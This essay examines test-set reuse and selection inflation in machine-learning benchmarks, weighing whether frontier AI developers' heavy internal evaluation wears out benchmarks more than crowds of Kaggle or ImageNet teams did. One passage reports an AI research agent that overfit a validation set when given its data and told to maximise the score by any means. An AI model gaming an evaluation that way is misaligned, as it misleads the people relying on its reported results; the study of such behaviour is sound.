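# Do a few AI developers running many internal evaluations wear out benchmarks that a crowd did not?

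## Test-set reuse and the argument about frontier developers

A test set is a fixed collection of examples meant for scoring machine-learning models, not training them. In image recognition, the examples are pictures with labels such as "frog" or "truck"; for a language model, they may be exam questions with an answer key. A benchmark is one or more test sets with an agreed scoring rule, so that different teams can compare their models. A leaderboard ranks the results. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt reduces benchmarking to a few steps: split the data into a training part and a test part, allow anything on the training part, rank the models on the test part, and let their builders compete. One of his examples is MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions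 on which chief executives now quote their companies' results to shareholders.

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, trace test-set reuse back to a dataset made at Bell Labs in 1959, when Bill Highleyman and a colleague scanned letters and digits written by 50 people. Woody Bledsoe, at Sandia Labs, asked for the punch cards, trained a character recogniser on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10, which may be the field's earliest test set. It misread about 60 per cent of the characters. Within a few years, Chao Kong Chow used the same split and lowered the error rate to 41.7 per cent.

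### Why a score on unseen items deserves trust

Suppose a model would correctly answer 70 per cent of all the questions that could have come from some source, and a test is a random sample of those questions. If the model's developers did not see the sample, its score will on average be neither too high nor too low, and the likely error shrinks as the test grows. In 19 cases out of 20, the score will be within about nine points of 70 on a test of 100 questions, and within one point on a test of 14,042.

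This guarantee covers only a model whose design does not depend on the test set. Hardt and Recht quote a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, which advises researchers to keep the test set in a "vault" until the analysis is over. In practice, popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations, and developers look at the results and keep building. A query is one evaluation of one model in which the model's builder sees the result.

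### Picking the luckiest of five

Suppose a developer tests five models on 100 questions, and each model has a long-run accuracy of 70 per cent. By luck they score 64, 68, 70, 72 and 76, and the developer keeps the last one and reports 76. That figure is six points too high, because the best forecast for that model on a hundred new questions is still 70. The error arises even though nobody trained the model on a test question or miscounted the results. Over many repetitions, if the luck of the five models is independent, the winner's score exceeds 70 by a little over five points on average.

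That excess is selection inflation, the part of a best score that comes from luck on the particular test items and from picking the highest of several scores. On a test as long as MMLU, it would be a bit less than half a point. It would also shrink if the five models tended to get the same questions right, because their scores would then rise and fall together and picking the best would add less luck. Researchers call the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong their model similarity. The inflation comes from using the scores to choose a model, so a developer who scored all five but released the one it had settled on beforehand would report an uninflated score.

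Real models behave in the same way, though often more mildly. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five small image and language benchmarks. In every run they tried 30 settings of the hyperparameters, which are values a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate. From the same 30 results, they picked one winner by its score on a separate validation set and another by its score on the test set. The second winner can't score lower on the test set than the first, so they measured how much higher it scored. The difference was statistically significant on every benchmark but often small compared with other sources of noise, such as the random split of the data. When all the competing models were selected by test score, their ranking hardly changed.

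### Adaptive selection and its look-alikes

In the example, the developer built all five models before looking at the scores. Developers usually check scores as they go. They change one ingredient, score the new model, and keep the change if the score rises. Some of the changes they keep would help on any question from the source, while others just happen to suit these hundred. Developers can't tell these apart from the score alone, so they keep both kinds and build later models on them. Choosing or designing later models based on earlier scores on the same test set is called adaptive selection.

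Test-set reuse can become very frequent. Hardt and Recht cite an account of the American speech-recognition programme of the 1980s, in which researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year ended up evaluating themselves every hour. A whole field can also adapt to a test set, as each team builds on what the others published. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes benchmarks as "stateful", meaning that a later method has to fit in with the techniques and tricks that have already done well on them.

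Concern about test-set reuse is at least half a century old. In a 1973 textbook that Hardt and Recht quote, Duda and Hart called it "training on the testing data" and remarked that it often goes unnoticed until new test samples turn up. Statisticians know a closely related problem. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes an analyst who uses the data to pick promising variables, fits a model to those variables on the same data, and then reports a standard significance level as if the variables had been chosen before seeing the data.

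The quantity at stake is the adaptivity gap:

adaptivity gap = score on the reused test set − expected score on fresh examples from the same source

The gap averages zero for a model that its builder fixed in advance, and a little over five points for the winner among the five. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, express the same gap as a model's true error minus its measured error, after a given number of queries in which each answer could shape the next attempt.

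Contamination, which can also inflate scores, means that test items or their answers were in the model's training data. This easily happens when developers train on text collected from the whole web. A contaminated model can score too high on its first query. Keeping the test items private protects against contamination but only partly against adaptive selection, because the scores themselves carry information about the hidden items. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes this as a slow leak and gives the example of ARC Prize, a competition whose organisers had by 2024 reported roughly 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting, in which models come to fit those particular tasks.

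Both faults raise the old score relative to a fresh one, so a measured gap does not reveal its cause. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) nevertheless discusses the two separately. It is mainly about test problems that end up in training data, but a section under its own heading covers the temptation to use a popular set of programming problems as the tie-breaker between similar checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. The paper likens this to p-hacking, the practice of running analyses until one comes out significant.

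Third, new examples of a different kind can make an old score look inflated when it is not. The United States standards institute NIST once issued a collection of handwritten digits in which Census Bureau employees had written the training part and high-school students the test part. If a recogniser had done well on the employees' digits and badly on the students', the difference would not have been evidence of test-set reuse. The makers of MNIST, a benchmark drawn from that collection, mixed the two groups' digits before splitting them into new training and test sets. This is why the definition of the gap includes the words "from the same source". That condition is hard to meet in practice, and accuracy can fall noticeably even on new data that researchers collected by the original procedure.

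### The argument

From 2018 on, researchers checked a number of heavily used benchmarks and found that progress on the old items had mostly carried over to new ones, even though the theory of adaptive selection implies that the benchmarks should have worn out. The argument about frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, concerns how far this finding generalizes.

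1. The reassuring record comes from settings in which many teams each made few queries.
2. That structure is part of the reason why the record is reassuring.
3. Frontier developers are few, and each of them scores very many checkpoints and ablations on the same benchmarks. (An ablation is a training run that changes one ingredient to see what it contributes.)
4. So the record does not show that the scores they report are free of selection inflation.

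The pattern in the third line may be called concentrated selection, which is adaptive selection in which one developer makes a large share of the queries and sees all its own results. For a frontier developer, these include the failures, the near misses and the scores of every abandoned variant, whereas a team in a crowd sees only its own few scores and whatever the others choose to publish.

The conclusion is only about what can be inferred from the older studies, and somebody could accept all four lines while believing that every frontier score is accurate. Showing that the scores are too high would take separate evidence, and some of the evidence points the other way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares two estimates of models' capabilities, one from benchmarks that AI companies had optimised for and the other from benchmarks they had not. The difference gave no statistically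 significant sign of optimising for benchmarks or of strategic reporting. An inflation of a point or two could perhaps be too small for such a comparison to detect, but it would be less likely to miss a large and general one.

The conclusion is also about scores, not rankings. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that benchmarks mainly give science rankings, because absolute scores don't replicate even between similar datasets. Someone who only wants to know which of two models is better could accept the fourth line and still get a mostly reliable answer, provided both developers had selected about equally hard. Fregonara and colleagues call the comparison unfair if only one has tuned on the test set.

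The argument depends mostly on the second line. If the number of teams had nothing to do with the good record, the record would carry over to frontier developers whoever made the queries, and the difference described in the first and third lines would not matter. The third line also omits two conditions. The developer must use the scores to make decisions, and must then report results on the same benchmarks. The argument would not apply to a company that chose its models on one collection of tests and published results from another, opened only at the end, however many checkpoints it had scored.

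### Who holds which part

There seems to be no canonical statement of the whole argument. Its parts come from different people, several of whom would probably not endorse the rest.

"Few queries each" is a fair description of competitions with a scoring server. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that ran for nearly three years from 2006, drew 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams according to Hardt and Recht, an average of fewer than nine per team. The description is more doubtful for open benchmarks such as ImageNet, the main image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s. Anyone could download the labelled images that served as its test set in practice and score a model on them as often as they liked, and nobody counted how often they did. Fregonara and colleagues point out that the official ImageNet example code for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, runs that evaluation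 after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint. A team working this way makes dozens of queries in a single training run.

Nobody seems to defend the second line of argument explicitly. The closest is Hardt and Recht's "leaderboard principle", which holds that researchers publish only when they clearly beat the previous best, so others never see the small score changes of unsuccessful models. Hardt and Recht present this as a publishing norm and do not tie it to the number of teams, though it could be read as a benefit of having a crowd, because it limits what each team learns from the others. Their formal model has a single "analyst" requesting scores, who might be one company or a thousand students.

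Some rival explanations don't involve a crowd. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) emphasises that models tend to fail on the same items, which would protect a lone developer too. Bertran and colleagues tested something like a lone developer, an AI research agent that repeatedly queried one validation set, and saw little harm under ordinary instructions. Harm appeared when they gave the agent access to the validation data and told it to maximise its score by any means. They argue that successful recipes can be written down in a few words, which leaves little room to encode the quirks of a test set. If that is the full explanation, the second line is false.

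Practitioners support the third line of argument. In slides for a course on how developers refine language models after their initial training, Nathan Lambert tells students that developers use benchmark numbers to settle every training decision: the mix of data, the hyperparameters, and which checkpoint ships. This is adaptive selection, and he teaches it as normal work. But he doesn't count the queries, and whether they are "concentrated" depends on that count.

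Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, come closest to making the whole argument. They describe much the same puzzle, that reuse is dangerous in theory even with a hidden test set and no contamination, while the replications and a study of more than a hundred competitions look reassuring. A leading explanation of the good record is that developers respond mainly to convincing improvements over the current best. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection can fail when there are many definitions of "best", one for each way of weighting a model's results on different tasks. They conclude that the ImageNet evidence does not establish that reuse is safe for developers who guide their work by many task-level comparisons.

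That has the form of the fourth line, but they reach it differently. They attribute the change since ImageNet to how much each query reveals. The number of developers sharing the queries plays no part in their account, and their model, too, treats all developers and users as one analyst. Hardt's essay also lists what distinguishes the era of language models from the ImageNet years: training data that nobody controls, benchmarks that combine many tasks, and models that surpass the people who grade them. It does not list concentration in a few companies. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development encounters the weakness they demonstrate.

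## What the replication studies found

The most direct way to look for an adaptivity gap is to collect fresh items and score existing models on them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers had tuned models on both for almost ten years, so if reuse wears out a test set, it should have worn out these two. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small pictures and a test set of 10,000. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and most papers report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images, which researchers also used for tuning.

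### New pictures for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The hard part was getting new pictures of the same kind. CIFAR-10's pictures came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million web images filed under keywords, so Recht and colleagues took new ones from there, matching the old test set keyword by keyword. One author chose pictures as the original student labellers had done, another removed the doubtful ones, and they ended up with 2,000. For ImageNet, they downloaded photographs from Flickr, the original source, mostly from the year after the original collection had ended. They paid online workers to mark which photographs showed the object in question, and kept 10,000. They ran no models on either set until they had finished collecting it, so the old models could not have influenced the choice.

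Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and, for the neural networks, by about 10 to 14 points on ImageNet, a loss equal to roughly five years of progress on that benchmark. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

| Benchmark | Model | Old score | New score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
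| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (smallest version) | 83.3 | 67.9 | 34 | 34 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Such a drop looks like proof of overuse, but it has several possible components. Recht and colleagues write it as a sum:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + effect of any change in the source + sampling luck in the new set

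With 10,000 new images, luck accounts for at most about one point of the drop in accuracy. To separate the effect of tuning from that of differences between the old and new images, the researchers compared models of different ages. Later models follow more rounds of tuning on the same images. If tuning had inflated the scores, later models should have lost more accuracy on the new images, and in the worst case scores would have improved only on the old ones. Instead, later models lost less. Each one-point gain on the old images went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images.

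The steepness of those lines is weaker evidence than it may seem. On an easy test, strong models crowd together near 100 per cent, and a harder test pulls them apart even if nobody has tuned on anything. Recht and colleagues sketch how this could work. Give each model a skill *s* and each image a difficulty, let the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(*s* − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A model's accuracy is then

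accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A harder test has a larger μ. If the spread of difficulty stays the same, every model drops by the same amount after the inverse of Φ is applied to its accuracy, and the ranking stays the same. On this scale, AlexNet, a network from 2012, lost 0.32 on the new ImageNet images, and the best model of 2018 lost 0.36. Sampling error might account for much of that difference. There is therefore no sign that six years of tuning opened a large gap, but the newer model did not lose less than the older one on this scale either.

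The new images may have been harder because of how they were chosen. Recht and colleagues recorded, for each photograph, the share of workers who had selected it as an example of its class. The average share was 0.71 for the old validation images and 0.73 for the main new set. They then built a second set only from photographs with a share of at least 0.7, which raised the average share to 0.85 and reduced the models' average loss from 11.8 points to 3.2. On a third set, made up of the ten most-selected photographs in each class, the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the old images. All three sets had correct labels and came from the same pool of photographs, and the models were the same, so the choice of photographs alone moved the scores by 14 points.

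This shows that a shift in difficulty can produce a drop of the observed size. It does not quite show that such a shift caused this one, because the main new set already matched the old images on the measure that was varied to produce the swing. Recht and colleagues therefore call the shift their "leading hypothesis".

A check in their appendix comes closer to isolating the effect of reuse. They split the CIFAR-10 training images into five parts and retrained three model designs, each time holding out one part and training on the old test images in its place. If years of tuning had fitted these designs to the old test images, the designs should have done worse on the held-out parts. One design scored 93.6 per cent on the old test set and between 93.5 and 94.0 on the five parts, against 84.9 on the new test images. The other two also did no worse on the held-out parts, and a similar experiment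 with one ImageNet model gave the same result. The held-out parts were not entirely fresh, because researchers also tune their designs to do well on the training images. Even so, the results make it unlikely that reuse inflated scores by several points.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse might inflate every model's score by roughly the same amount. The comparison between models would miss this, because the ranking and the slope would not change. This matters because the argument about frontier developers concerns the scores themselves, and selection could inflate all of them at once. On ImageNet, however, the inflation from simply picking the highest-scoring model must be small. With 50,000 images, a model with a long-run accuracy of 76 per cent will usually score within 0.4 points of it, and even the luckiest of 10,000 equally good and independent models would gain less than a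 point. Developers who use the scores to guide further changes could in theory gain more.

### The lost MNIST digits

Recht and colleagues wished that benchmark makers would keep a "super hold-out", extra data from the original collection that stays hidden for years. MNIST, the handwritten-digit benchmark, turned out to have something like one. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but published only 10,000, and the other 50,000 went missing. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed them from the NIST scans. The published description of the image processing was vague, so they adjusted their own version until it reproduced the official training digits almost pixel for pixel, then applied it to the lost test digits.

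The reconstruction was good enough to trust. A LeNet-5, a small neural network from the 1990s, misread 0.82 per cent of the official test digits and 0.81 per cent of the reconstructions of those same digits. On the 50,000 lost digits it misread 1.08 per cent. Other models slipped in the same way:

| Model | Error on the 10,000 published digits | Error on the 50,000 lost digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
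| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| Best model tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

These gaps are tiny in absolute terms, but several models made about a third more mistakes on the lost digits than on the published ones. The models again ranked almost the same on both sets. For nearest neighbours and support vector machines, the settings that did best on the published digits also did best on the lost ones.

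Yadav and Bottou conclude that test-set "rot" exists but is much less severe than people had feared. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* cites the same work as showing no overfitting. The results are consistent with either reading. All the models were tested on the same two sets of digits, so if the published digits happen to be slightly easier, every model will score lower on the other set, and the drops are not independent evidence of overfitting. The nearest-neighbour method, which compares a digit with stored examples and has hardly anything to tune, lost 0.24 points, about as much as LeNet-5, and decades of adaptation can hardly explain that loss. The published test set is also unusual in that nearly half of it comes from just 48 writers.

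Yadav and Bottou give a statistical reason for the stable ranking. A comparison of two models on the same digits is far more robust than either model's score. Suppose one model makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 digits and another makes 170, with 40 digits that only the first gets wrong and 10 that only the second does. By their calculation, the second model's lead would hold up at 95 per cent confidence even if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons, provided researchers had fixed them all in advance. But after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on the first model's score would be half a point either way. Researchers can therefore still use a benchmark to pick the better model long after its scores stop being accurate to within a few tenths of a point.

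### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, builds a super hold-out into nearly every contest. It splits the test items into a public and a private part, usually at random, and contestants submit predictions for all the items without knowing which are which. They see only their public scores during the contest. Kaggle reveals the private scores at the end and uses them to decide who wins. The difference between a submission's two scores therefore estimates its adaptivity gap. When the split is random, both parts come from the same source, so a change of source can't explain the difference.

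In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 that Kaggle scored by plain accuracy, especially the four largest.

| Contest | Submissions | Public items | Private items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 |
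| Allstate purchase prediction | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 |
| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 |
| Cdiscount product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 |

The researchers first plotted each submission's public score against its private score. If contestants had been fitting their models to the public items, public scores would have kept rising while private scores levelled off. In 33 of the 34 contests, the two scores tended to be nearly equal. The exception was a contest on detecting the surface under a robot, whose organisers confirmed that the public and private items came from different distributions.

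Next they kept only the top tenth of submissions by public score, where inflation should be greatest. Public and private scores still agreed in the voting and Cdiscount contests. On the private items, the best Allstate entries did about one point worse and the best speech entries did about one point better. Selection inflation can explain only the Allstate result.

Roelofs and colleagues ran a finer test, asking how often chance alone would produce the differences they saw between public and private scores. For each submission, they took the total number of mistakes, assumed the test items had been split at random into a public and a private set, and calculated the probability of a difference at least as large as the real one. If only chance is at work, these probabilities should spread evenly between 0 and 1. They roughly did in the voting contest, but the other three contests had too many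 small ones. This excess looked largest among the top tenth of submissions, smaller among all submissions, and smallest among each team's first submissions.

Adaptive selection would produce that order, since a team's first submission cannot draw on its own earlier scores. But the size of the effect is hard to estimate from this pattern. With almost 200,000 test items, as in the Allstate contest, even a trivial difference gets a tiny probability. Many contestants use the same software libraries, so their scores are correlated, but the calculation assumes that each entry has its own random split. The calculation also counts differences in both directions, including those of speech entries that did better on the private items. In the Allstate contest, even the first submissions' probabilities were not evenly spread, which suggests that feedback did not cause part of the difference there.

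Roelofs and colleagues compared all 34 contests by averaging public minus private accuracy over every submission in each contest. Most averages were within two points of zero, about equally on either side. This measure dilutes any inflation at the top. If the best tenth of entries each gained two points from luck and the others gained nothing, the average would be only 0.2 points. If a single winner among 20,000 entries gained five points, the average would not visibly change. Yet a developer who publishes a benchmark score is usually publishing the winner of some internal contest. The plots of the top tenth, which are the source of the figure of about one point, are better evidence for that case, but even the top tenth of the speech contest contains more than 2,400 entries.

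Five contests had clearly larger average gaps, and Roelofs and colleagues treat them as outliers. One is the robot contest. Another used about 4,000 recordings of brain activity from only seven people. A third had just 90 public items, and the other two had 209 and 100 private ones. Very small private sets give noisy scores, and in the outliers the gap narrowed among the very best submissions, where adaptive selection should have widened it, so it is fair not to count these contests as proof of overuse. But as Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge, small test sets are also where selection can most easily favor submissions that scored well by luck. In three of the four largest contests, the public set was so big that chance would rarely move a score by even half a point, so we can learn little from them about what heavy selection would do to a test of a few hundred items.

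The researchers plotted the average gaps against the size of the test set, public and private parts together, and concluded that 10,000 examples is a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting. They add that a reliable recommendation would need a broader investigation. MMLU meets that minimum, but the hundred private tasks of ARC Prize fall far short of it.

The other 86 contests used different measures, such as how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The plots looked much like those for accuracy, but with more scatter among the top entries. Kaggle releases only total scores for these contests, which are not enough to calculate error bars, so Roelofs and colleagues could not tell how much of the scatter was noise.

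### How much of a crowd was it?

The first line of the argument describes this record as the work of many teams that each made few queries. That description fits Kaggle well. *Tensorflow Speech Recognition Challenge (2018)*, a personal page about the speech contest, lists 1,315 teams, which works out to about 18 submissions per team. The Cdiscount contest had 627 teams and about nine submissions per team. Keen teams no doubt submitted far more often than these averages, but Kaggle also limits them. A set of Kaggle rules reprinted on HeroX, a site for prize contests, caps daily submissions and allows each person only one account.

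The description is less certain for ImageNet. Its official test set had a server that limited submissions, a limit Baidu broke in 2015. But Recht and colleagues replicated the validation set, which has no such record of queries, though we can count where the models came from. The list of ImageNet models has 67 entries, of which 66 also appear in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. Nineteen of the 67 are Google designs, such as Inception, MobileNet and NASNet, and another 13 are versions of Microsoft's ResNet, so two companies designed nearly half the list. Many entries are the same network in another size or programming library, so there are fewer independent designs than entries.

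Seven of the 67 models came from automated architecture search, in which a program proposes many network designs, scores them and uses the scores to decide what to try next. These seven include the top four models, two Google designs in two versions each, which also took the top four places on the new images. On CIFAR-10, the top five models all used AutoAugment, which Google developed by searching for useful ways to distort training images. On the new images, those five ranked first through fourth and sixth.

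The best performers in the most famous replication came from heavy selection inside one company, and they held up. This weakens the case for crediting the good record to a crowd. It is not a direct test of concentrated selection, though, because the company's searches scored candidates on images held back from the training data, not on the test sets that were replicated. A company can evidently select very hard on one collection of images and carry the gain over to another, but this doesn't show what happens when it selects equally hard on the benchmark it reports.

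An opposite objection is that the crowd did not work independently. Researchers read each other's papers and downloaded each other's code. The ImageNet list includes Inception-ResNet, which combines ideas from Google and Microsoft, and several older networks with a later add-on called squeeze-and-excitation. The best CIFAR-10 model combined Google's AutoAugment with a network that another group had published. Kaggle's rules, as HeroX reprints them, forbid teams from sharing code privately but let them share it with everyone on the forums. If each team starts from whatever has scored best so far, thousands of people may be acting partly as one analyst making many queries. The benchmarks' good record would then already cover something like concentrated selection, and the contrast with frontier developers would be much weaker.

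*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* offers some support for this. On average, a pair of its 66 ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the images, compared with the 62 per cent expected if models with the same accuracies made independent mistakes. The paper attributes this similarity to practitioners' shared assumptions, experience and standard practices. But copying need not be the main reason. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8 per cent of the images and wrong on the same 4.7 per cent, and some images may be easy or hard for any model trained on the same data. If so, models from labs with no contact would also agree more often than they would by chance.

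Teams that copy each other also learn only from what the others publish, so the ImageNet community was somewhere between thousands of separate teams and a single developer who sees every failed attempt. None of these studies compares a test set that one developer queried heavily with a similar one that many teams queried lightly, so they cannot show whether spreading the queries across teams contributed to the good results.

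## Whether one developer's queries do more harm than a crowd's

Whether a test set lasts longer when many teams share the queries depends partly on the number of queries, but how developers use the scores can matter far more.

### Two rates of error

Suppose developers score *k* models on *n* test items. If they settled on all the models before seeing any scores, the largest error grows only about as fast as √((log *k*)/*n*). The reason is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value. The chance that any of the *k* scores is off by more than ε is at most

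2*k* · exp(−2ε²*n*)

On a 500-item test, the scores of ten models will therefore all be within 7.7 points of the models' true accuracies at least 95% of the time. For 10,000 models, the margin is 11.4 points.

The calculation changes when scores guide the design of later models. A 500-item test has 501 possible scores. If a developer would build a different model after each one, there are 501 possible second models and 251,001 possible third models. The developer builds only one of each, but which one depends on the test items, so a guarantee has to cover them all. Each query multiplies the number of possible models, so the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to *k*, and the margin grows to about √(*k*/*n*), ignoring constants and smaller factors. After 500 queries on 500 items, that margin is 100 points, so the guarantee no longer limits the error.

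*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a strategy that can produce errors of that size on a test with hidden yes-or-no answers. A developer submits many sheets of random answers, keeps those that score at least half, and then answers each item by majority vote among the kept sheets. On 500 items, the kept sheets score about 51.8 per cent on average, so each of their answers is slightly more likely than not to match the key. The vote combines these small advantages. After 100 random sheets, the voted sheet scores about 60 per cent, and after 1,000 about 79 per cent. Picking the best of 1,000 sheets would give about 57 per cent. On new items, all of these sheets would still be right half the time.

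Nobody develops a language model by submitting random answers, but Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) note in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the vote resembles boosting and other common ways of combining models. They also found that serious damage is hard to do when each item has many possible answers. Their best attack on ImageNet's 50,000 images used a good model's predictions to narrow down the likely labels, and it gained only about three points from 5,000 queries. They doubt that a well-intentioned practitioner would use such an elaborate attack by accident.

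### Ten thousand queries, shared or not

If a developer only picks the highest score, the overestimate grows more slowly, on the order of √((log *k*)/*n*). On a 500-item test, if every model has a true accuracy of 70 per cent and the models' errors are independent, each score has a standard error of about 2.05 points. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the top score's expected overestimate is that standard error times the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, the best of 10 models scores about 3.2 points too high, the best of 100 about 5.1, the best of 1,000 about 6.6, and the best of 10,000 about 7.9.

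Suppose either one developer makes 10,000 queries or 1,000 teams make ten each, and everyone reports their best score. The top score is the best of 10,000 in both cases, and is 7.9 points too high. With 1,000 teams, the typical team's score is the best of only ten, and is 3.2 points too high. Spreading the queries across many teams therefore doesn't help a reader who looks only at the winner, but it gives a much more accurate figure to one who looks up a particular team.

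A leaderboard with a few heavy users has no such modest entries. If five developers made 2,000 queries each, all five would report scores about seven points too high. This would hardly affect the ranking, because the excess is the same for all. But if one developer made 10,000 queries and an equally good rival made only ten, the heavier user would lead by an average of 4.7 points through luck alone.

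The size of the test also matters. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, the best of 10,000 equally good models would score only about 1.5 points too high. But even ten queries carry some risk. In experiments by Fregonara and colleagues, choosing settings by test score gave a detectable advantage after at most three settings on four of the five benchmarks, and after about 15 on CIFAR-10.

So the second line of the argument fails if it means that a crowd's best score is more trustworthy than a lone developer's. But concentrating queries in the hands of one developer does matter in other ways.

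One reason a single developer's queries can do more harm is that the developer releases the top-scoring candidate, whose score is inflated by luck. In a crowd of a thousand entries, most users will never use the one with the most inflated score, but a company that has scored 10,000 candidates makes the top one its product. The developers of GitHub's Copilot code-editing model did this on a small scale when they shipped a checkpoint from each of two training runs that had the run's highest score on a 19-item test (*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, 2026).

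A lone developer can also combine all its results. In the earlier yes-or-no test, a team that uses the majority vote to combine ten random sheets scores about 53 per cent, and the luckiest of 1,000 such teams reaches about 60. One developer who combines 10,000 sheets scores about 99 per cent. If people only pick the best single sheet, the top score looks the same whether the sheets belong to one developer or to 1,000 teams, but if they combine sheets, the lone developer can do far more damage. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to ordinary work. A developer who keeps a hundred small changes because each seemed to raise the score is doing something similar, though most of those changes presumably bring real improvements too.

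A developer that runs a test in-house can see which items each model missed, while a contest server usually returns one number. On a yes-or-no test, one set of item-level results reveals every correct answer, so the number of queries no longer limits what the developer could learn. Honest developers use such results to find and fix weaknesses. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development*, describe this as the normal cycle, in which developers look at the model's mistakes, sort them into kinds and try a fix. They warn that after many rounds the developer's decisions may overfit to the items, so their system shows developers one set of examples and hides another. But anyone who downloaded ImageNet's validation images could study individual mistakes too, so access to items distinguishes frontier developers from Kaggle contestants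 more than from the people whose results make up the ImageNet record.

Finally, a lone developer can keep its poor scores private. An outsider who sees a score of 78 can't tell how much to subtract without knowing whether it was the best of ten or of 10,000, but the developer can. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tests a correction that adjusts the winning score by resampling the benchmark's items. In simulations with models half a point apart, the correction reduced the inflation in the winning score, although near-ties remained hard to rank. A developer with a complete log has the data for such a correction, so concentrating queries in one developer could even make published scores more accurate if it chose to use the log that way.

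### When some models really are better

All these figures assume equally good models, which is the worst case when a developer simply picks the highest scorer. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that, for models fixed in advance, real differences in quality can only reduce the inflation, because luck has less effect on which model wins when one is truly better.

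*Decision System Engineering* gives a formula for the size of the reduction. Let *V* be the variance of a score's error, and let the reliability λ be the share of the variation between scores that reflects true quality. The winner's expected excess is then

√(*V*(1 − λ)) × the expected maximum of *k* standard normal draws

Applied to the 500-item test, with a standard error of 2.05 points throughout, this gives the following inflation in percentage points:

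| Standard deviation of true accuracies | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| 2.05 points | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 4.1 points | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

In the middle row, true quality varies as much as luck does. The best of 1,000 models will score about 9.4 points above the average model, and half of that lead reflects true quality. In the bottom row, four fifths of the lead does. Choosing the top scorer on a noisy test therefore yields a better model, but its score exaggerates how much better it is.

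*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks for AI agents, measures the real gain from selecting attempts by score. It chose the attempt with the best development score out of eight, then scored that attempt on hidden tests. The chosen attempts averaged 32.2 points on the hidden tests, compared with 25.8 for a random attempt and 38.0 for always choosing the attempt that did best on them. The hidden tests played no part in the choice, so selection did not inflate the 6.4-point gain over a random attempt. The development score was still fallible, since 134 of 896 software attempts passed every development check but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

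The row of the table that describes a frontier developer probably changes during a project. Early experiments may differ a lot in quality. Neighbouring checkpoints from the end of one training run hardly differ, so they are close to the top row. But checkpoints this similar also tend to miss the same items, which reduces the inflation.

A small test can also show a large gap without repeated queries, because an easy set of items raises every candidate's score from the first query. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines automatic loops that rewrite a program's instructions and keep whatever scores best. In one comparison, the final score on the selection items exceeded the score on other items by 13.8 points when the loop selected on 16 items, against 3.0 points with a larger set. Most of the gap on 16 items was unrelated to selection. Before any loop had changed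 it, the starting program already scored anywhere from 8 points too low to 17 points too high on the various sets of 16.

### Reacting only to records

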